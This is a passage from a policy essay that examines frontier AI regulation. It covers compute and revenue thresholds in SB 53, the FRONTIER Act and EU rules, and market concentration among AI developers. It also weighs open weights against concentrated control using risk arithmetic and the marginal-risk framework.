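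Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement offers less assurance than it would if they had used separate data. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their ranges, but they had used data from those same years to build the model. The database also leaves out many smaller models, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. Even so, both pessimists and optimists about AI investment would expect the number of models over 10^26 to grow severalfold by the end of the decade.

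These figures count models, but the market charge is about companies. In Epoch AI's 2025 list, each developer had 2.75 models on average. At that ratio, 81 models would mean about 30 developers. The true number will probably be lower, because the leading companies release new models every year and will account for a growing share of the total. But even 15 developers would be three times today's five.

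A developer whose best model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the American threshold, would reach 10^26 in one year if its training runs grew fivefold annually. At 4.6-fold growth, Epoch AI's trend for the largest runs, it would take between twelve and thirteen months. Over the same year, a leader that began at Grok-3's level would go from 4.6 × 10^26 to about 2 × 10^27. The smaller company would therefore legally become a "frontier developer" while its largest run used about a twentieth of the leader's compute. It may not be able to raise the money to keep up that pace, but even with slower growth it would eventually cross the threshold.

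In California, a newly covered company with less than $500 million in revenue would owe only the lighter duties, such as publishing a short notice with each model. Analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection list the notice's contents as a website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A company could write one in an afternoon, so for several years most of the companies added to California's count will have very little to do. In Europe, the same company would have crossed the threshold long before, and the rules have no lighter tier for companies with small revenue.

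Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, an idea the 2023 white paper had already discussed. If a rule applied only to models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, it would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, with a range of roughly 6 to 35. This would keep the number small, but a company's legal duties would depend on how much computation its biggest rival had used, which the rival may keep secret. And a model that regulators considered dangerous one year would drop out of the rules a year or two later, although it would be no safer. That matters if the danger comes from a model's absolute abilities rather than its lead over other models, and for a biological weapon the absolute abilities surely matter more.

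### Companies close to the line

Any threshold creates a sudden jump in duties. A developer in California whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million moves from the lighter duties to the full ones. If the change cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the line but 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. The rule therefore favours the largest developers over the smaller ones it covers, as critics expect. But 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford to train a frontier model. The critics' case would be much stronger if the revenue threshold were $10 million.

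Revenue is also an odd measure of a company's importance in AI. A company-wide test counts money from oil, advertising or phones, so Saudi Aramco would face California's full duties with its first model trained on more than 10^26 operations, while a specialist laboratory with a better model and few customers would not. That makes sense for competition, since Aramco can afford the lawyers, but it leaves a gap in safety. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise supports the FRONTIER Act, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything and still escape independent verification. It would owe only the basic duties, because the middle tier also requires revenue. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either the revenue test or the spending test. That would close the gap, but it would also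 bring in any firm with $5 billion in revenue that trained one large model, however little it otherwise spent on AI.

Rules that count affiliates' revenue could cover small developers. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, says SB 53's revenue test may include the revenue of a developer's major investors. If so, a start-up with $20 million in revenue could owe the full duties because a large technology company had bought part of it. AI start-ups often raise money from such companies, so this could affect several of them. The FRONTIER Act's text counts only companies that control the developer or share its controlling owner. A draft statute by Ball, a policy analyst, sets control at 25% of the voting interests, which would spare most firms with a minority investor.

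Frontier rules could cover many more companies if they also applied to those that modify existing models. Kumar and Manning warn that their forecasts leave such companies out. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that European officials seemed likely to cover a modified model separately only if the changes significantly altered its risk. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it counts the computation in "the original training run" along with any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, a start-up that spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a published open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP has made a frontier model and must meet the basic duties. On another, only the start-up's own computation counts. The bill requires officials to define a substantial modification, but that may not settle whose computation to add up. Congress could settle it with one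 sentence, but if it doesn't, nobody can say with much confidence that the bill covers only a handful of companies.

Developers can also pass their costs on to customers, but the amounts are probably small, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can spread a safety team's salaries across all of them. Rules on the use of AI, which Howard and others prefer, could burden customers more directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill on discrimination by AI systems. They argue that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Howard's own proposals were narrower, so the Texas bill doesn't fairly represent his position. But it does show why frontier rules compare well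 with many of the alternatives on the number of companies covered.

### Capable models under the line

A threshold based on training computation can also keep the count low by missing models that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that could outperform many larger ones at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had trained it to reason through a problem before answering. Such models do better with more time and computation to think, but the threshold doesn't count computation used to answer. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained both small models with less than 10^25 FLOP, so even the European threshold would miss them.

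The California legislature's analysis of SB 53 names DeepSeek's R1 as a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But R1 is not on Epoch AI's list of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. If Epoch AI's list is right, R1 used less than a tenth of the computation needed for the bill to apply.

Supporters of the thresholds can answer that computation was always a rough proxy, and that the companies with the largest models are also likely to have the most capable ones. But the safety plans in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to a company's *frontier models*, so a small, capable model from OpenAI can fall outside the rules even though the company is covered. Lowering the threshold enough to catch o1-mini would bring in many smaller developers, so advocates who want to be able to say they regulate only a few companies have to accept that the rules will miss some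 dangerous models.

King suggests also covering any model that scores high enough on tests that the Commerce Department chooses. This would catch a small but dangerous model, and it would also give officials more say over who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan see another problem with rules that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, which is that developers can avoid the extra duties by not looking for those properties.

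### Who may change the numbers

Fixed thresholds go out of date, so someone has to be able to revise them, and whoever does so can also decide which companies the law covers. SB 1047 would have given this job to a new state board. An early draft of SB 53 gave it to the Attorney General but barred that office from extending the rules to developers with less money or well behind the frontier. The Department of Technology now has only an advisory role. It will report every year from 2027 after consulting academics, industry and the open-source community, and may suggest criteria other than computation and revenue. If the legislature does nothing, the threshold will stay at 10^26 and more companies will cross it.

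European officials have much more freedom. They can move the 10^25 threshold up or down, and can designate a model below it based on factors such as its size, its test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to models that the threshold misses. This helps them cover models like o1-mini, but it does little to address the fear of official discretion, because a developer can't be sure from its own records whether the rules will apply to it.

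King thinks the FRONTIER Act should let officials lower its compute threshold as well as raise it, because better algorithms could let someone build an equally dangerous model with less computation. The U.S. House of Representatives version tells officials to set each threshold to cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk and leave out the others, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but the same clause forbids that. The restriction protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. It doesn't stop a large developer from lobbying for higher thresholds to get out of the top tier, although officials would have to publish their reasons and wait 180 days before a change took effect.

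### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules based on a property of the company. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and neither author was speaking for the government.

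Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is that annual spending would be easier to administer as a trigger than training computation. Training computation used to be easy to count, but it is now unclear whether to include the computation used to produce synthetic training data, a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier copy, or learning that continues after release. A developer near the threshold could count in whatever way keeps it just below, and regulators would have to investigate its training records to find out. A company's accountants already track its annual spending. They also think the list of leading companies changes more slowly than those companies' models do, so legislators would need to revise a spending trigger less often.

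They also argue that some of the danger does not come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Rules that apply to the company could cover all of these risks, and its small models as well as its large ones. American law already regulates many financial firms this way, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky.

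Spending has some of the same weaknesses as computation, though. According to Epoch AI, investment in the largest training cluster has been growing about threefold a year. If a company's research budget grew at that rate, it would go from $200 million to $1 billion in about a year and a half, while computation takes about a year to grow fivefold. A spending trigger would therefore also need regular revision, but somewhat less often. Accounting choices matter too, and Ball's draft statute tries to limit them by counting only spending that standard accounting rules recognise and that goes mainly to frontier research, excluding general overheads. A $1 billion line would also miss a company that built a dangerous model cheaply, the same gap that o1-mini and R1 reveal in the compute thresholds.

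SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already go partway by adding company-level tests to the compute threshold. Replacing that threshold entirely with one based on spending would do more to keep small developers out of the rules, including a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model. It would do less for critics who worry about state power, because a regulator responsible for a whole company can ask how it vets its staff, guards its secrets and uses its models internally. Officials would oversee fewer companies but learn far more about each one.

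## Would frontier AI concentrate without regulation?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI led American AI before any state's frontier law took effect, so advocates infer that something other than law concentrates the industry. In August 2026, Amodei wrote in a reply to Gavin Baker on X that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He attributed this to the *scaling laws*, the regular improvement in a model's performance as its developer uses more computation to train it. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) treated the remark as a concession. Amodei was also defending regulation, and his company, Anthropic, gains from the concentration he describes.

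The defence works only if scale drives out smaller developers and safety rules add little to that effect. The evidence on scale is mixed, and how much the rules add depends mostly on which developers are exempt.

### The cost of reaching the frontier

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when released. They found that the cost of chip depreciation and electricity for the final training run had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million in 2023. But buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer without chips would need.

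If the trend held, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The cost of buying the hardware was growing slightly faster, at 2.5-fold a year, and would reach roughly $26 billion for such a run. These projections extrapolate from data that end in 2023, so only their order of magnitude deserves much trust. Cottier and colleagues also estimated that experiments and failed attempts brought the total computation to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied most closely, researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost.

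More recent figures show the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and, speculatively, that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26, about 24 times as much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says frontier developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips.

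Once a developer has a model, it can serve another customer fairly cheaply, so the developer with the most customers can spread its fixed costs furthest. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) conclude that as the cost of developing frontier models rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. They think this helped push several start-ups into deals with larger companies that year. Microsoft, for instance, hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal. No American frontier AI law was in force that could have caused these deals.

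Being ahead may also help a company stay ahead. AI models now write code and do other research work, so a company with a better model in-house can build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra warn that the leader could keep pulling further ahead unless progress gets harder quickly enough to offset the advantage. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI to build AI perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

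However, Korinek and Vipra also had to revise their view of the market. When they circulated the first version in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead over every rival. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a popular user ranking. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and competition had pushed prices down almost to the cost of running the models. The economists call the market contestable for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", a demanding condition. But at that point, even with these high costs, the market had several fierce competitors and no monopoly.

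### How many firms can survive?

A simple model shows when compliance costs would change the number of firms. Suppose the industry earns a yearly margin M, which is its revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Each firm pays a yearly fixed cost F for chips, researchers and experiments, and C to comply with safety rules. If the firms share the margin equally, n of them can survive only if

n(F + C) ≤ M

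The number of survivors is therefore M/(F + C), rounded down. The figures below are hypothetical, but an F of $20 billion is close to the hardware cost that Cottier and colleagues' trend implies.

| Market | M | F | C | M/(F + C) | Surviving firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, no rules | $110 billion | $20 billion | 0 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Frontier, with rules | $110 billion | $20 billion | $50 million | 5.49 | 5 |
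| Small developers, no rules | $400 million | $50 million | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Small developers, with rules | $400 million | $50 million | $50 million | 4 | 4 |

At the frontier, a $50 million compliance cost is 0.25% of a firm's fixed cost, and compliance would have to cost more than $2 billion a year to drive out the fifth firm. Among small developers, the same $50 million doubles each firm's costs and cuts their number from eight to four. If the law exempts them, all eight survive. Amodei's reply therefore holds only for rules that exempt small developers.

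He relies on this himself, writing that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. That slightly overstates SB 53's exemption, because low-revenue companies above the compute threshold still have the bill's lighter duties. But those duties should cost far less than $50 million.

In the model, a licence might also do more damage than paperwork, because chips lose value while a developer waits for permission. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive. If a developer spent its $20 billion entirely on chips and they sat idle for six months, they would lose about $3 billion in value, enough to drive out the fifth firm. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime, though it would also lose sales. To reassure critics, advocates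 who want to block releases therefore need to show that the tests would be quick, not just that a safety plan would cost little.

Growth in costs could easily matter more than either. If F grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs, while M only doubles, the frontier market would go from five firms to four after one year and three after two, without any regulation. If M tripled each year instead, it would have room for six firms after one year and eight after two. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

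Real firms don't share a market equally, and a price war among several of them would shrink M. The rounding can also mislead, because if M were exactly $100 billion, even a $1 compliance cost would drive out the fifth firm. But an M of exactly that size would be a coincidence, and the comparison between large and small developers doesn't depend on it.

### Cheap catch-up

Developers with much less computation have kept close to the leaders, which counts against the claim that scale decides everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number. The table lists some index scores beside Epoch AI's estimates of training computation.

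| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
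| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese companies, and their three models listed here are open-weight. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, using about an eleventh of the computation. It also roughly matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computation, though Epoch AI suspects that xAI used computation inefficiently. The scores are uncertain by several points either way, but Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 and used less computation.

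Developers behind the frontier can copy some of what the leaders spend money to discover. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers, including DeepSeek, built similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess. Epoch AI also thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

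Followers can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. When researchers used R1 to train smaller models, one with 32 billion weights scored 73% on a mathematics competition and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%, compared with R1's 80%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computation a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so Epoch AI doubts that such companies can fully compete at the frontier. The leaders could also keep their best models to themselves, which would prevent followers from distilling them.

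The gap between open-weight and closed models is short for now. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous estimate, from October 2025. That lag isn't trivial, since Epoch AI compares the difference in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is also longer on some skills, such as about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. All of these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they don't measure how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

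Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, seven weeks after the four-month estimate. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot claimed that it scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes it as a rival to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's scores suggest that a commercial lead is hard to keep. They don't refute his claim, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and still lag at hacking.

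Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which has long championed open source, told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, whereas nobody had done economically valuable work with R1.

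The entry model shows why this evidence is awkward for advocates. If a competitive developer needs $20 billion a year, scale concentrates the industry and compliance costs hardly matter. But if copying cuts that figure to a few hundred million, scale has a much weaker concentrating effect, and each dollar of compliance takes a larger share of a follower's budget. A badly drawn rule would therefore do the most harm to the developers who provide the best evidence against Amodei's first claim.

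Moonshot is not quite a garage start-up, though. By 2024 its investors included Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies.

### Do open weights pass power to the owners of chips?

Amodei argues that open weights help a little but "simply shift the concentration" to those with the most computing power, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware providers. His company sells access to closed models, and Moonshot's low prices threaten that business. But K3 gives his argument some support. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each query, but Tom's Hardware points out that whoever runs it has to store them all. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A university could manage that, but very few households could, and serving millions of users takes far more chips.

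The figures on chip ownership fit Amodei's claim less well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The cloud companies, which Amodei adds as an afterthought, are therefore the main owners. OpenAI and Amodei's own company, Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Google, which is also its competitor, and from Amazon.

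Epoch AI thought that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though their share may grow quickly. It put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%.

This leaves plenty of capacity on which other people can run open models, and the owner of the chips has less power over those people than the seller of a closed model has over its customers. A company that sells a closed model can raise its price, alter it without notice or ban a customer from using it. A cloud company that hosts K3 can do all of that on its own machines, but the customer can take the same weights to another host. Open weights therefore disperse control over how people use and modify a model, which is most of what Howard and Konwinski want. Amodei has a stronger argument about who can train the next model. Holding a model's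 weights doesn't give anyone the computing power to build its successor, and people who rely on open models need a well-funded developer to keep giving them away.

Developers change their minds about releasing open models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of them in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions promised for later. Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. A company that falls behind has a commercial reason to give its model away, since few people would pay for it, and that reason disappears if it catches up.

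### Regulation could still add to concentration

Even if Amodei is right that scale would leave only five frontier developers in an unregulated market, that doesn't settle whether his proposals would reduce the number to four. Critics who say the proposals would concentrate the market are concerned with that further reduction, and losing a firm matters more when there are only five.

A small number of firms also doesn't prove that any of them has much market power. The economist Carl Shapiro has warned against inferring one directly from the other, because efficient firms can win a larger share without any weakening of competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites his warning and adds that the answer depends on how the market is defined. Five developers that undercut each other every few months may treat customers better than twenty that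 don't. Judging a safety rule would therefore require looking at prices, how easily customers switch and whether new developers keep arriving, as well as the number of firms.

If frontier AI concentrates without regulation, the critics' worry may become more pressing. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the first version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, found a tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier and intense competition behind it. It listed regulatory capture among the dangers of such a market and warned that incumbents might lobby strategically to keep rivals out. The two economists, who both had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI, do not oppose regulation. They recommended that governments consider regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, while competition authorities kept the market open to newcomers.

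A few rich companies can agree on what they want from legislators more easily than a hundred small ones can. If scale produces only a few frontier developers, as Amodei says, they will have the money and the motive to influence the thresholds. His reply depends on those thresholds, so advocates who use it have a particular reason to keep frontier developers from setting them.

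## Is the spread of dangerous capabilities worse than concentrated control?

Critics of restriction value open weights because they let users decide for themselves what to do with a model. Many safety advocates see that freedom as the main danger, because a person who can run a powerful model unsupervised can also use it to attack others. They concede that limiting access concentrates power, but think that for the most dangerous capabilities this is less bad than letting them spread.

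*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known version of the idea. Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and he expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. He calls the people who would wreck civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". They pose little nuclear threat today because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states and no terrorists can make. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that science will never find such an easy weapon, though he doesn't claim that one exists.

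### Counting the holders

A short formula captures the worry. Suppose that n people or groups could each carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has a probability q of doing so in a given year. Each refrains with probability 1 − q, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.1%, the annual risk is about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with a thousand, even though the holders in the larger group are no more malicious than those in the smaller one.

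*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017) uses this model to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. The median wait for disaster is roughly 0.7/(nq) years, or about 139 years with five holders and eight months with a thousand. To guess how many people could one day misuse biotechnology, Sotos searched a database of medical papers and found nearly 180,000 names on five or more recent articles about genetic techniques. If all of them had the means, and each had only a one in 26 million chance of using it in any year, there would be an even chance of disaster within a century. The head count is crude, since people who publish on gene editing can't necessarily build and deliver a weapon. But the calculation shows how small q has to be to keep the risk low when n is large.

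The formula assumes that holders act independently, that one act is enough to cause the catastrophe, and that there is no effective defence. Relaxing these assumptions doesn't always favour the same side of the argument. If a thousand people follow the same model's instructions and those instructions contain an error, all their attempts fail together, and the real risk is lower than 63%. The assumption that one act is enough fits a contagious virus much better than a hacked company. Sotos treats defence as reducing n, because an attacker whose weapon no longer works is not a holder.

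The last assumption is that q is the same for everyone. For a given average, unequal probabilities raise the risk that someone attacks. If one of the thousand is certain to attack and the other 999 never would, the average is still 0.1%, but the risk is 100%. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that AI makes such inequality more likely. The people who can make a biological weapon today are mostly highly trained scientists with careers to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers usually lack the skill and discipline. A model that guides an amateur through the work step by step would give the second group the first group's ability.

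He also gives what he considers the best objection, that having the ability doesn't mean anyone will use it. A disturbed loner may not have the patience for months of laboratory work or may fear catching the disease. Amodei would even bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks a rare motive "only has to materialize once". This is the formula in words, and it also depends on q, which nobody has measured.

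The arithmetic doesn't show that n is rising, either. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why such data might not settle the question. He knows of no "recipes for ruin" today, meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage, but he expects that someone will eventually find one. Past trends might not predict that discovery, just as a trend line from the 1930s would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

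Nielsen suspects that people's answers depend largely on their professional training. He thinks physicists and chemists have a feel for what might lie hidden in matter and that most economists don't. He admits that this is intuition and that people are entitled to ask for more, but describing a recipe in enough detail to convince the sceptics would also help attackers.

### When a few holders are the greater danger

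Five holders of a dangerous capability are safer than a thousand only if each of the five can't do much more harm than one of the thousand and isn't much more likely to do it. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one harmful act multiplied by the harm it would do, with the harm from an attack by one of the thousand set at 1. All the inputs are hypothetical.

| Case | Holders | q per year | Chance that at least one acts | Harm per act | Expected harm per year |
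|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few holders | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |
| Many holders | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 | 0.63 |
| A few, able to do far more harm | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 200 | 1.0 |
| A few, more harmful and likelier to abuse | 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 10 | 0.96 |
| Many, with defences that stop 99% of attempts | 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

If each actor has the same probability q of misusing AI, concentrated control becomes the worse option once one of the five can do about 127 times as much harm as one of the thousand. That ratio is hard to reach if both harms are terrorist attacks. It is much easier to reach if the few could seize a country, since a dictatorship equipped with advanced AI might rule hundreds of millions of people for generations. And if the few are more likely to abuse their position, as Howard would expect of companies and officials with a lasting lead, concentrated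 control becomes worse at a ratio well below 127.

Amodei largely accepts this. After discussing bioterrorism, he writes that people should worry "likely substantially more so" about the use of AI to seize or hold power. He ranks the possible culprits, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He calls the last awkward to say as the head of one, and says AI companies' governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. Nielsen also warns that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in the service of a Vladimir Putin. An advocate who holds these views can't simply say that the spread of capabilities is worse than concentrated control.

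However, publishing a model's weights adds a thousand new holders to the original five, who keep their models, chips and staff. Openness therefore reduces the total danger only if it reduces the danger from the original five by more than the new holders add. Howard thinks it would, but the public would still lack the chips to match a company or a state that can run millions of copies at once.

Counting each company as one holder also understates how many people have access to a dangerous model. If 200 employees at each of five developers could copy the weights or run the model without safeguards, there would already be a thousand holders. Developers can vet and monitor their employees, which nobody can do with people who download a file, so q should be lower for employees. But an advocate who says that only five companies hold a dangerous model still has to explain how many people inside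 them have access to it.

### Nonproliferation

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed rapid proliferation among their reasons for regulating frontier models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, turned that concern into a security doctrine. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt used to run Google. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, when the paper appeared, and has since taken charge of AI development at Meta. All three have ties to large AI companies, though their plan would restrict those companies too.

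Some AI safety advocates reason that threats can deter states but not terrorists who are willing to die, so governments must limit what terrorists can do, as they already try to do by controlling uranium and nerve agents. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, developers would guard their models' weights against thieves and disloyal employees, and the public versions of models would refuse dangerous requests. They also want an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

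Hendrycks and colleagues' plan is narrower than the charge of concentrating power suggests. It aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and several states would still have powerful AI. They reject a single American project to build superintelligence because they expect rival states to sabotage it. They also prefer legal liability to licensing for AI developers, since good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They don't think companies can keep model weights from the best-resourced spies, and they advise against trying, partly because it would mean driving out the many Chinese researchers at American laboratories.

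Under the proposed chip controls, sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could report their location and stop working without regular authorisation. Officials could use such a system to shut down a dissident's computers as easily as a terrorist's. Bostrom's version is even more uncomfortable, because he thinks full protection against easily made weapons would require constant worldwide surveillance. For biology he suggests milder steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. The more seriously one takes the danger of many people holding dangerous capabilities, the more state power it seems to justify, which is much what Howard feared.

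The comparison with uranium is also weaker than it looks, because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied at almost no cost. The plan relies on chips being scarce and cites a correlation of over 95% between training computation and test scores. But Moonshot has nearly matched its American rivals with far less computation, so tracking the biggest chip owners wouldn't reliably reveal who can train a capable model.

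### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, so a model that only repeats a library book doesn't spread a dangerous capability to anyone new. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk the standard question to ask about open release. The paper's 25 authors included Arvind Narayanan and Seth Lazar, who had joined Howard in responding to the extinction statement, and staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish, host or promote open models.

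Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to take six steps:

1. Say who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the test to seven studies of misuse, covering harms from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

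In their own two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already produced vast numbers of them and anyone could run the software on a phone. They thought it was too late to stop those models from spreading and that governments should target the images and the specialised tools instead.

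Under this formula, the risk a model adds depends heavily on how many groups can already mount an attack. If a thousand can, a model that enables a hundred more raises the yearly risk from 63% to 67%. If only five can, the same model raises it from 0.5% to 10%.

It also shows a weakness in the test, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten models in a row each enable a hundred new groups, starting from none. No single release raises the risk by more than ten percentage points, and each raises it by less than the one before, but after the tenth the risk is 63%. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could call every release safe. Comparing each model with the situation at a fixed date, or with a world without such models, would avoid this. Kapoor and colleagues do allow for baselines other than the present.

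Advocates also argue that the facts have changed since 2024. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested its models might double or triple an amateur's chance of success in some areas of weapons work, though Anthropic ran those tests and sells the safeguards. Advocates also say the burden of proof is misplaced, because a developer can't withdraw an open model if evidence of danger is found after its release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that release is irreversible and that their framework doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

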